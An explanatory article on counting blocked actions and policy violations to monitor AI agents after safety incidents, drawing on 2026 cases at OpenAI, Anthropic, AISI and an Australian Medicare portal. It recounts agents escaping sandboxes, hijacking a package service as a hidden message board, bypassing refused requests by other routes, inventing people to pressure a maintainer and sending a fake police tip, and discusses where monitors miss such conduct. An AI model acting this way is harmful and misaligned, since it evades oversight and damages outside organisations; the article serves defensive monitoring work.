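# Monitoring blocked actions and policy violations in AI agents after a safety incident

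## What are blocked actions and policy violations, and why count them after an incident?

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Each action is a tool call, which is a request to run one tool. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end. The company operating the agent can place software between the agent and its tools to check each call and refuse some of them. Counting these refusals, along with breaches of the operator's rules, gives a running measure of whether the agents are staying within their limits.

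Operators most need counts of blocked actions and policy violations after something has gone wrong. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An operator in that position repairs what it knows about and then has to find out whether the repair worked, which it can't learn from tighter restrictions alone. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that constraints depend on someone being able to predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. Counting blocked actions is a form of monitoring that takes little extra work, since the software that does the blocking can also log them. But the counts are easy to misread, largely because the response to an incident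 changes them too.

### One tool call, from proposal to log

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and one entry contains text that an attacker wrote to look like an instruction. The agent reads it, and its next tool call is a database command that reads out the table of users and deletes an audit log. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will act for the attacker. The example comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which presents open-source software built to catch such calls before they run.

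AEGIS is an enforcement point, software between an agent and its tools that checks each call against policy and allows it, blocks it or holds it for approval. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, handles finding and running tools. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the protocol does not define a layer that decides whether a given call should run, so something separate has to do this.

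When an agent makes a tool call, AEGIS intercepts it and suspends the agent. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns of known danger, such as attempts to read password files. It then checks the call against the operator's own policies. AEGIS blocks calls that violate a policy, lets low- and medium-risk calls run, and holds high-risk calls for a person to allow or block. That person sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for suspicion. AEGIS logs every decision, and each record depends cryptographically on the one before, so later tampering can be detected.

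Other operators use the same three outcomes. OpenAI (2026) says that the network policy for its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It logs approval decisions and the network's allow and deny events, along with the user's original request.

The block rate is the number of blocked actions divided by all tool calls checked in the same period, so it depends on which calls count as checked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, an isolated area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 crossed its boundary and went to a second agent for review, which approved 713 and denied 7. The block rate is 0.07% if the sandbox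 counts as a check on everything inside it, and about 1% if only reviewed actions count. Either choice is defensible, but an operator who switches between them during an investigation will see the rate change about fourteenfold even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

A denial does not usually end the session. In the same snapshot, four of the seven denials led the agent to a safer way of doing the job, and three led it to stop and ask the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar process in one mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier, in this case a second language model, judges the riskier calls, and the agent receives each denial with the reason and an instruction not to work around it. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. A single session can therefore add as many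 as twenty blocked actions to the day's count.

Calls held for a person's approval are seldom blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals are presumably right, since most prompts concern routine commands. But in a coding study that a research vendor ran for Anthropic, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, a person's logged approval is weak evidence that a call was harmless.

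### Blocked is not the same as forbidden

A blocked action is a tool call that the enforcement point refused, rightly or wrongly. A policy violation is an action or attempt that breaks the operator's rules, even if nothing blocked it. Either can occur without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably and dashboards may put them on the same chart.

| | Action stopped | Action not stopped |
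|---|---|---|
| **Rule broken** | An upload to an internal drive failed, and an agent at Anthropic tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier denied the call. | An internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, as Srikumar and Nguyen report. |
| **No rule broken** | In a test by Yuan and colleagues, AEGIS flagged six ordinary database queries as attacks because their wording resembled a known trick. | An agent looks up customer reviews in order to summarise them, and the query runs. |

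"Rule" in this table means what the operator wants to forbid, which may differ from what the software matches. For example, the six queries in the lower left were legitimate but matched a pattern in AEGIS that was too broad. Srikumar and Nguyen do not name the rule that the Meta agent broke, but it is hard to imagine a company data policy that would have permitted the exposure.

Actions in the lower-left and upper-right cells count as either blocked actions or violations, but not both. Anthropic has measured how often its classifier makes each kind of error. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it let through 17%, or about nine actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

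The right row for an action is not always obvious. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. If a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code), two careful reviewers might disagree about whether that permits overwriting the shared code's history. A count of policy violations therefore depends on a fair amount of human or machine judgement. A count of blocked actions is easier to collect because it only records what the software did, but it is a less direct measure of what the operator wants to know.

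### What a block is evidence of

Every block shows that the control worked on that call and that something attempted the call. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A security team can fairly count this as a success, but only a classifier with a 17% miss rate stopped an agent on ordinary work from destroying a great deal of other people's work. More blocks can mean better controls or worse behaviour, and an operator cannot tell which from the total.

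The total also doesn't show why the agent made the attempt. Anthropic lists four reasons for a dangerous action: the agent is overeager and exceeds what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, a prompt injection has redirected it, or the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Blocking the action is a sensible defence in all four cases, but all four can then add to the same count, as can a harmless call blocked by an overly broad rule.

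A low count of blocked actions, or even a count of zero, offers only limited reassurance that agents are behaving safely. As Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) stress in *guardscope*, a control checks only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. It may also decide wrongly about the actions it does check. Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that a control checks and records. If coverage falls, the number of blocks can fall even though the agents behave exactly as before.

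### What an incident changes

On an ordinary day an operator might let all these ambiguities average out. After an incident it cannot, because several things have changed together.

One reason to count blocked actions and policy violations after an incident is that the weakness behind it may still be open. Repairs address what investigators have understood so far, which may be little early on. OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its agents had misused, but the agents regained internet access through it on 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete. Outsiders may also learn from the incident. OpenAI warns that as comparable capabilities spread, others may deliberately use them to carry out attacks. This is a forecast, but an operator whose weakness has become public has reason to expect people to try to exploit it.

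The operator's own changes after an incident can also raise or lower the count of blocked actions. For a high-severity incident, Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* advises disabling the affected policy rule or tool and switching the agent to read-only mode if possible. A disabled rule no longer produces blocks, but a read-only agent produces more of them if it keeps trying to write. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier the company built for its test environments after incidents of its own in July. The classifier blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The new rule can only add blocks, but ending the task prevents repeated attempts that might have followed the first. Anthropic also paused some evaluations for a time, and these produced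 no calls or blocks while they were paused.

Rules written after an incident also tend to be broad. According to SC Media, a computer security trade publication, narrow detection rules miss new kinds of failure, but broad ones flag legitimate work.

Finally, the count can rise because staff look harder after an incident. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. It now requires them for all tool-using evaluations of its more capable models, and it has used what it learned from the investigation to make them better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour. Where the monitors had not run before, their count of violations started at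 zero and could only rise. If a team moves from reviewing one session in ten to reviewing all of them, it should expect to find about ten times as many violations even if no agent has changed its behaviour.

### Three explanations for a change in the counts

When the numbers move after an incident, then, the team has three hypotheses to separate:

- **The same problem persists.** The repair failed or covered only part of the weakness, and the behaviour behind the incident continues.
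- **A new problem has begun.** An attacker has arrived, or the agents have started to misbehave in some way unconnected with the original cause.
- **Only the measurement has changed.** The agents are doing what they did before, and new rules, different traffic or closer review have changed what the team counts.

These hypotheses can be true together, and after a serious incident the measurement will nearly always have changed to some degree. Each calls for different work. If the problem persists, engineers have to return to the repair. If there is a new problem, they have to investigate it separately. A change of measurement requires only a new baseline, which is the count or rate to expect if nothing new is wrong. The most dangerous error is to mistake a persisting problem for a change of measurement, and it is easy to make because there will always be a recent rule change that seems to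 explain the numbers.

To test that excuse, a team needs to know which rules applied to each call. Microsoft tells responders to preserve every policy decision and the rules that matched it, and SC Media recommends collecting a snapshot of the agent's configuration as evidence. Without these records, the team can't tell whether last week's rules would have blocked this week's calls.

This and later calculations use an invented fleet of agents that runs 2,000 sessions a day with 20 tool calls each, or 40,000 calls a day, all of them checked. Before the incident, the enforcement point blocked 120 calls on a typical day, a block rate of 0.3%. These figures are hypothetical but plausible. The Codex snapshot's rate, measured over all actions, would give 28 blocks a day on the same traffic. Anthropic's 0.4% rate of blocking harmless calls would give 160 if it held for every call, so all 120 of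 the fleet's normal daily blocks could be mistaken.

Suppose that a week after the incident the count is 180 blocks a day, or 0.45%. Any of three causes could produce that total. Agents may be making 60 attempts a day of the kind that caused the incident, which the repaired control now blocks. Someone may have planted instructions on a web page that the agents often read. Or a new rule may be blocking 60 harmless calls a day that were previously allowed.

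A steady count can be just as misleading. Suppose the operator pauses half the fleet as a precaution, and traffic drops to 20,000 calls a day. If the block rate stayed at 0.3%, there would be 60 blocks a day. But if the agents still running attempt forbidden actions often enough to double the rate to 0.6%, there would be 120, the same number as before the incident.

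## What did the warning signs look like in the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI had to judge whether a repair had worked before it knew how serious the problem was. Its agents set off three alerts between 27 June and 19 July 2026, but staff did not link the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July. OpenAI has since published a technical report with a timeline, so readers can compare each alert with what the agents were doing at the time.

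This case and the three that follow are a small sample, and most of the facts come from the organisations that ran the agents. As far as the accounts show, none of the agents was working for a customer. They were in evaluation, training or internal use, often without safeguards that a customer's agent would have. Something also went wrong in all four cases, and companies seldom publish alerts that weren't followed by an incident, so early signs look more telling in these accounts than they did to the person on call.

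### From the first alert to the restart

All three alerts trace back to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could get software packages from an internal service, and the problems centred on that service.

There were signs before any alert. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not finish its task without the internet, so it tried to get access by breaking into the package service, but failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service. Around the same time an internal team noticed both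 the message board and the forbidden internet access, though OpenAI does not say what the team did.

On 27 June a security tool reported a port sweep inside the research environment. A port sweep is a systematic check of which machines on a network will accept a connection, and attackers often start with one. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

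Those responders were right about where the sweep came from, but knowing which evaluation an agent belongs to doesn't show whether it is keeping to its task. This was harder than usual to judge in ExploitGym, because a port sweep is roughly what one would expect from an agent told to hack something. The message board is harder to explain by those instructions, since the agents were working on separate tasks and the service existed only to supply software. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before the alert. They kept that access, and used it to run their own commands, until 4 July.

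The same mistake is easy to make in an ordinary company. Suppose an alert flags odd database queries, and the queries turn out to come from the finance team's reporting agent. It is now less likely that a stranger with a stolen password is behind them, but the agent may have read a planted instruction, or may have concluded that it needs the payroll table to finish its report. Someone still has to open the session and compare what the agent did with what the user asked for.

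The agents used the package service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July, and the outage triggered the second alert from OpenAI's monitoring the next day. This time responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised, along with other changes that amounted to a full takeover of the service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt service began taking traffic at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after OpenAI says it opened the incident.

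OpenAI made sensible repairs to the weakness that responders had found. It removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and limited the kinds of request that agents could make to it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. However, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though one team had seen it in May and the responders of 27 June had seen it again. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

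### What a team watching for recurrence could have seen

From 6 July, a team checking whether the trouble was continuing would have had several events to examine. The times come from OpenAI's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Refused? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service | Yes |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach a public bug-tracking page on the internet | No |
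| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent posts the first note on a new message board | No |
| 9 July, 08:46 | Agents begin using the service to send requests to arbitrary outside addresses | No |
| 9 July, after 16:03 | Agents try to obtain administrator rights on the service | Yes |
| 9 July, at night | An agent that has taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tries to reach the internet | Yes, but it then gets through another way |

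Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July, more than four and a half days after the three refusals at the top of the table, so a team that had understood those refusals would have had time to act.

It's less clear that anyone would have understood the refusals. They could mean that the repair was working or that something was still trying to get out, and probably both were true. OpenAI does not identify the sender. Cyber evaluations had not yet resumed, so the requests may have come from other work, or even from a responder testing the fix. A team would have needed to trace all three requests to a session before drawing any conclusion.

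Three refusals would also go unnoticed in the invented fleet that blocks 120 calls on a typical day, because they would raise the count only to 123. They would stand out only in a separate count of attempts to reach outside addresses through the package service, because that count should have been close to zero after the repair.

Refusals may have fallen between 6 and 9 July, just as the trouble resumed, because agents that have found a working route have less reason to make requests that the service will refuse. OpenAI lists notable events rather than every refusal, so the daily figures could look different. Still, on the available evidence, the successful requests were the clearer sign. A service that supplies software packages has no obvious reason to fetch a page from a bug tracker, and a log of the addresses it contacted would have shown it doing so on 8 July.

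The denied request of 9 July is the easiest warning sign to interpret because it came from an agent that had already taken control of a machine outside its sandbox, so no innocent routine task could explain it. The network control blocked the request, but the agent then got past the control. The block was the only part of the episode that went well, and a team that recorded it simply as a success would have left out the bypass.

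There were also reasons to expect a recurrence regardless of the counts. OpenAI had trained the model behind the new message board during the period when agents had the old board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on. The repair changed the package service but not the model's tendency to look for a way out.

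ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever answered correctly in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't solve its task in the intended way has a strong reason to try other ways, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it removed these tasks before the restart. A cautious team could have started by watching the sessions in which agents worked on them.

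OpenAI has since extended its monitors of written reasoning to such evaluations. It claims that these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

### The alert that led to the discovery

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual calls involving identities and access rights in the research environment. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym. This time they stopped the evaluation, but they only began to do so at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and created another administrator account.

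None of this was part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, and that OpenAI's package service appeared in its investigation. The companies needed both sets of records to link the break-in to OpenAI's agents.

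OpenAI therefore discovered one incident while investigating another. This was partly luck, because no alert about the agents' work on Hugging Face had reached anyone. Of the three alerts between 27 June and 19 July, the first was for a pattern of network activity, the second followed an outage, and the third was for calls that looked unusual. None came from counting refusals, and OpenAI mentions no alert for any of the refusals in the table.

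### Three other cases

The other detailed cases come from three sets of accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives its own account in its *Incident Report* (2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from the Australian technology publication Information Age, covers government emails and text messages about the breach of an Australian Medicare portal. Anthropic (2026) has assessed four break-ins by its own models, and in October it reported a further set of less serious cases.

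| | Signal | Delay | Who noticed | Would a count of blocked actions have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | Unusual data transfers leaving a test system | Up to three days before the alert, then about an hour to contain | AISI's security team | Probably not |
| **Medicare portal** | Websites refusing an agent's requests | About eight weeks until OpenAI recorded it, and twelve until it told the government | OpenAI, reviewing past runs | Only if OpenAI counted refusals by outside websites |
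| **Anthropic's reviews** | None that anyone acted on at the time | About seven months for the oldest break-in | Anthropic, reviewing past runs | In most cases, no |

AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

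On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI then stopped all related evaluations and shut off internal access to its most capable models.

AISI and OpenAI each traced an alert to its own hacking test, but they made opposite decisions. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's staff, because AISI's team found an attack on an outsider, which is harder to explain away than a port sweep. AISI was also acting a week after OpenAI had made its incident public, when people in the field knew what such an alert might mean. Still, AISI's response shows that stopping first is practical, at least for an evaluation, where no customer is waiting for the result.

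A count of blocked actions would have been little use here because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally refuse dangerous requests. The most important refusal came from the human maintainer, who rejected the code. Detection was somewhat fortunate. General security monitoring caught the behaviour, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged it sooner. An agent that had used an ordinary connection throughout might have gone unnoticed for longer.

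Later replays suggest that the attack was more than a freak event. Anthropic replayed the session from one point, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). The starting point matters because the agent was already partway through its task. Still, a team that stopped only that session and left the same model running on the same challenge would have had good reason to expect more trouble.

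On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that this happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried a portal for Medicare statistics, where it was denied certain information. The agent broke in by another route and retrieved both public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

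Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying, "There were blocks which were clearly coming back." These blocks came from the government's server. OpenAI's own controls would probably not have stopped an agent from visiting a public statistics site to look up statistics. An operator can record these outside refusals because the agent receives them as the results of its tool calls. A count of refusals alone would be noisy, since websites often refuse automated visitors. A refusal followed by a new kind of request to the same site is rarer and much more worrying.

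Failed attempts are also easy to dismiss afterwards. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's visits to three other sites as "entirely normal" because it had obtained only public information. But at one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data, according to Information Age's later timeline. That visit was harmless if judged only by what the agent took, but the failed attempt came just before the breach and was the best warning of it.

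OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to tell the agency.

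OpenAI chose the second delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it better to share partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. If he is right, the organisation whose server issued the refusals would have learned nothing from them. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much shorter than twelve weeks, though it is the company's own account of one case.

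After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August only because it was assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. A first search that finds few incidents is therefore weak evidence that there are no others, even when the searchers know what they are looking for.

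The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that in all four cases Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Because there was no working network barrier, a count of blocked connections would have been zero, the same as in a sealed environment where no agent tries to leave. Someone could have distinguished the two by deliberately attempting a forbidden connection and checking whether it was blocked.

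Anthropic then widened its search from cyber evaluations to web searches, internal use and training. The incidents it found, published on 9 October, were milder. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that models submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. In one evaluation, an unreleased model was given a practice version of a government form to fill in. When the practice form would not open, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* notes that this happened several times. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without sending it, but sent it because it wrongly expected another confirmation page, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

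These cases would have affected a count of blocked actions differently. When a model submits a form it should have left alone, no control blocks it, so the count does not rise. Other cases began with a refusal or an error from an outside server, as in Australia. In a few cases, models got around limits in Anthropic's own web tools. Those cases are the most likely to have left blocks in Anthropic's logs, although the published accounts do not show whether they did.

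Counting policy violations would not have been straightforward either. One model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid sending forms. Most people would call this a violation, but a monitor that checked the agent's actions against the written instructions could reasonably have passed it. The police website marked the message as spam, so no investigator saw it and nobody complained. Anthropic told the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks.

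Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In its tests, its new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the result is little evidence of how the tools would handle those it has yet to find. An AI systems expert cited by Mint suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that they missed or did not disclose.

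Searching for missed incidents afterwards is slow and expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age. It has notified more than 100 organisations so far. Most companies that run agents could not afford a search on that scale, so they depend much more on noticing warning signs while the agents are still running.

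## Which counts are worth watching?

A company that lacks the resources to search billions of past runs can still keep running counts of what its agents do. Seven counters are worth considering after an incident. Each is a fraction, because the number of blocks means little without knowing how much the agents did.

| Counter | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| **Block rate and blocked sessions** | Blocked actions; sessions with at least one | All tool calls checked; all sessions |
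| **Blocks by rule and severity** | Blocks under one rule | Calls to which that rule applies |
| **Further attempts after a block** | Sessions in which the agent tries again for the same goal | Sessions that continued after a block |
| **First use** | Sessions with a tool, destination or identity new to that kind of agent | All sessions of that kind of agent |
| **Human decisions** | Approvals; overrides; disagreements | Calls held for approval; blocks; calls that two people judged |
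| **Violations found later** | Allowed actions that turn out to have broken a rule | Allowed actions that someone reviewed |
| **Health of the control** | Actions with no decision record; policy-engine errors; actions checked | All actions; all decisions requested; all actions |

### One session or a hundred

Suppose blocked calls in the invented fleet rise from the usual 120 a day to 220. The extra 100 could come from one agent repeating the same refused command, or from 100 agents that each made one refused call. The block rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.55% in both cases.

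The share of sessions with at least one block distinguishes a single looping session from blocks spread across many sessions. If the usual 120 blocks fall at random, they occur in about 117 of the day's 2,000 sessions, or 5.8%. One looping session raises that share to 5.9%, while blocks in a hundred sessions that would otherwise have had none raise it to nearly 11%.

If one session is looping, someone can stop it and read it. The cause is probably local, such as an instruction that the agent can't carry out with its permissions. If the blocked actions are spread across a hundred sessions, stopping one achieves little. The team has to find what the sessions share, which could be a new rule, a model update or a web page with planted instructions. Reading about ten sessions side by side is a reasonable way to start.

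Blocks spread across many sessions aren't necessarily more dangerous than repeated blocks of one agent. A careless rule change can block a hundred harmless sessions, while an agent that attacks one control a hundred times may eventually get through. Retry limits also affect the count. Under Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row, that agent's repeated attempts would add 3 blocks instead of 100.

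The share of blocked sessions has its own weakness because it depends on session length. If every call has a 0.3% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is 5.8% in a session of 20 calls (1 − 0.997²⁰) and 26% in a session of 100. A team whose sessions grew from 20 calls to 100 would therefore see the share more than quadruple with no change in its agents' behaviour. These figures are rough because real blocks tend to cluster, but it makes sense to compare only sessions of similar length.

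### Tool errors need a count of their own

A tool error happens when a tool can't do what the agent asked, for example because the agent wrote a date in the wrong format. A policy block happens when the enforcement point refuses a call that might have worked. Both look like failed calls in a log, and some software files them together. ai-tool-guard, a small library for checking tool calls, marks the record of a policy check as an error when the call is denied. A developer reading one session can then spot denials easily, but a dashboard that counts errors will also count every block.

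Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, the monitor withheld about a third of the answers. The share of tasks answered wrongly, as measured by crude text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions.

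Gurram then rescored the runs with a stricter automatic check, which compared each answer with what the tools should have returned. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks this check could verify. An unmonitored run got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, while 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of that difference may be noise, since two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of labels. Still, the monitor showed no sign of picking out the wrong answers.

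That result is for the whole monitor, but its error rule did better than its number rule. By the text-matching score, agents in the unmonitored run failed 85% of the 139 tasks that the error rule stopped, compared with 56% of all tasks. However, many of the errors occurred because the software running the agents in the test had not given them the format each tool required. Once Gurram supplied the formats, the error rule fired on only 2.7% of runs.

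The error rule also missed a more serious fault, where a call has a wrong but valid argument, such as another patient's identifier. Such a call runs without an error, so the rule doesn't count it. When Gurram replaced one argument in a call this way, the rule fired on 3.2% of the 374 altered runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the change.

The study gives a good reason to keep tool errors out of counts of policy blocks. It doesn't show that those counts are useless, because it used simulated tools and looked for wrong answers. An operator who improved its tool documentation in the week after an incident could see failed calls drop sharply and wrongly credit the repair. Elastic, a security software company, separates tool errors from policy blocks in its ready-made detection rules for Amazon's Bedrock AI service. One rule detects repeated validation errors by a user, and another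 detects repeated violations in a session of guardrails, which are checks on what goes into or comes out of a model.

Refusals by outside systems, such as the Medicare portal, need a third label, because a log that records only success or error would not distinguish them from errors caused by a slow connection.

### Which rule blocked the call

Counting blocks separately for each rule makes small changes visible, such as the three refusals by OpenAI's rebuilt package service on 6 July.

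The block rate should be the number of blocked calls divided by the number of calls the rule could have blocked. Suppose agents make 400 requests a day to outside addresses and a rule blocks 4 of them, or 1%. After an incident, the operator cuts outside requests to 40 a day, but the rule still blocks 4. The rate is now 10%, which suggests that attempts to reach forbidden addresses are continuing. If the operator had divided by the fleet's 40,000 daily calls instead, the rate would have stayed at 0.01%.

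A count for one rule can rise because agents are making more forbidden attempts, because someone has widened the rule, or because of how the software assigns blocks to rules. If the software stops at the first match, reordering the rules moves blocks from one count to another. If it records every match, one blocked call can add to several counts, and the counts for individual rules can add up to more than the number of blocked calls. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, part of the documentation for its logging library, allows several findings for one check, each with its own policy and severity.

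Severity labels help reviewers decide which blocks to read first, but they are less useful for measuring trends. The person who writes a rule usually sets its label, based on what that kind of call could do. A block on deleting a database might be labelled "high" even if the database was an empty test copy. If someone raises the label on a common rule to "high" after the incident, the count of severe blocks will jump even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

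### What the agent does after a block

An agent's further attempts after a block are more informative than the block itself. If it tries to reach the same result with a different tool, it has treated the limit as an obstacle instead of accepting it and stopping to ask the user. The count has to include attempts that succeed, as in the Medicare case, since those do the most damage.

A team can start by looking for calls that follow a blocked action in the same session and act on the same target. Suppose the enforcement point refuses a database command that would delete the customer table, and the agent then writes a script to delete it. A simple search would link the two attempts because they share a target. Linking attempts is harder when the target changes along with the tool. When the Anthropic agent turned from an internal drive to a public code-sharing site, only a person or a second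 model could have recognised that the goal was the same.

This counter can make good behaviour look bad. A simple search might count a switch to a safer method as another attempt, as some agents made in OpenAI's Codex snapshot, so someone has to check whether the new call would also have broken the rule. Some software also repeats failed requests without the model choosing to. If the operator ends every session at the first block, the agents can't try again, so those sessions should be left out of the denominator. Otherwise, a change in procedure will look like an improvement in behaviour.

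First use counts sessions in which an agent uses a tool, contacts a destination or acts under an identity (an account or credential) that agents of its kind haven't used before. It doesn't depend on a block, so it can detect an agent that has already found an open route. It would catch events like the OpenAI package service's fetch from a public bug tracker.

It only works if the team groups agents sensibly. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections because normal behavior varies widely between agents. It suggests tracking outbound email for a customer-support agent, for example, and executed commands for a coding agent. The same reasoning applies to first use. A research agent visits new websites all day, so a new destination means little, but a new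 credential should be rare. For an agent that writes a monthly report from one database, either would be worth checking.

The count of first uses will be high whenever the history is short, including after a rebuild that wipes the old records. If the history includes the incident, the count will be too low, because the destinations that agents misused then will no longer count as new. The count also can't detect harmful use of a familiar tool, such as an agent deleting the wrong files with its usual command line.

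### Reviewers' decisions and later findings

The approval rate reflects the reviewers' behavior at least as much as the agents', as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. It could rise because agents are making more reasonable requests or because reviewers have stopped reading them.

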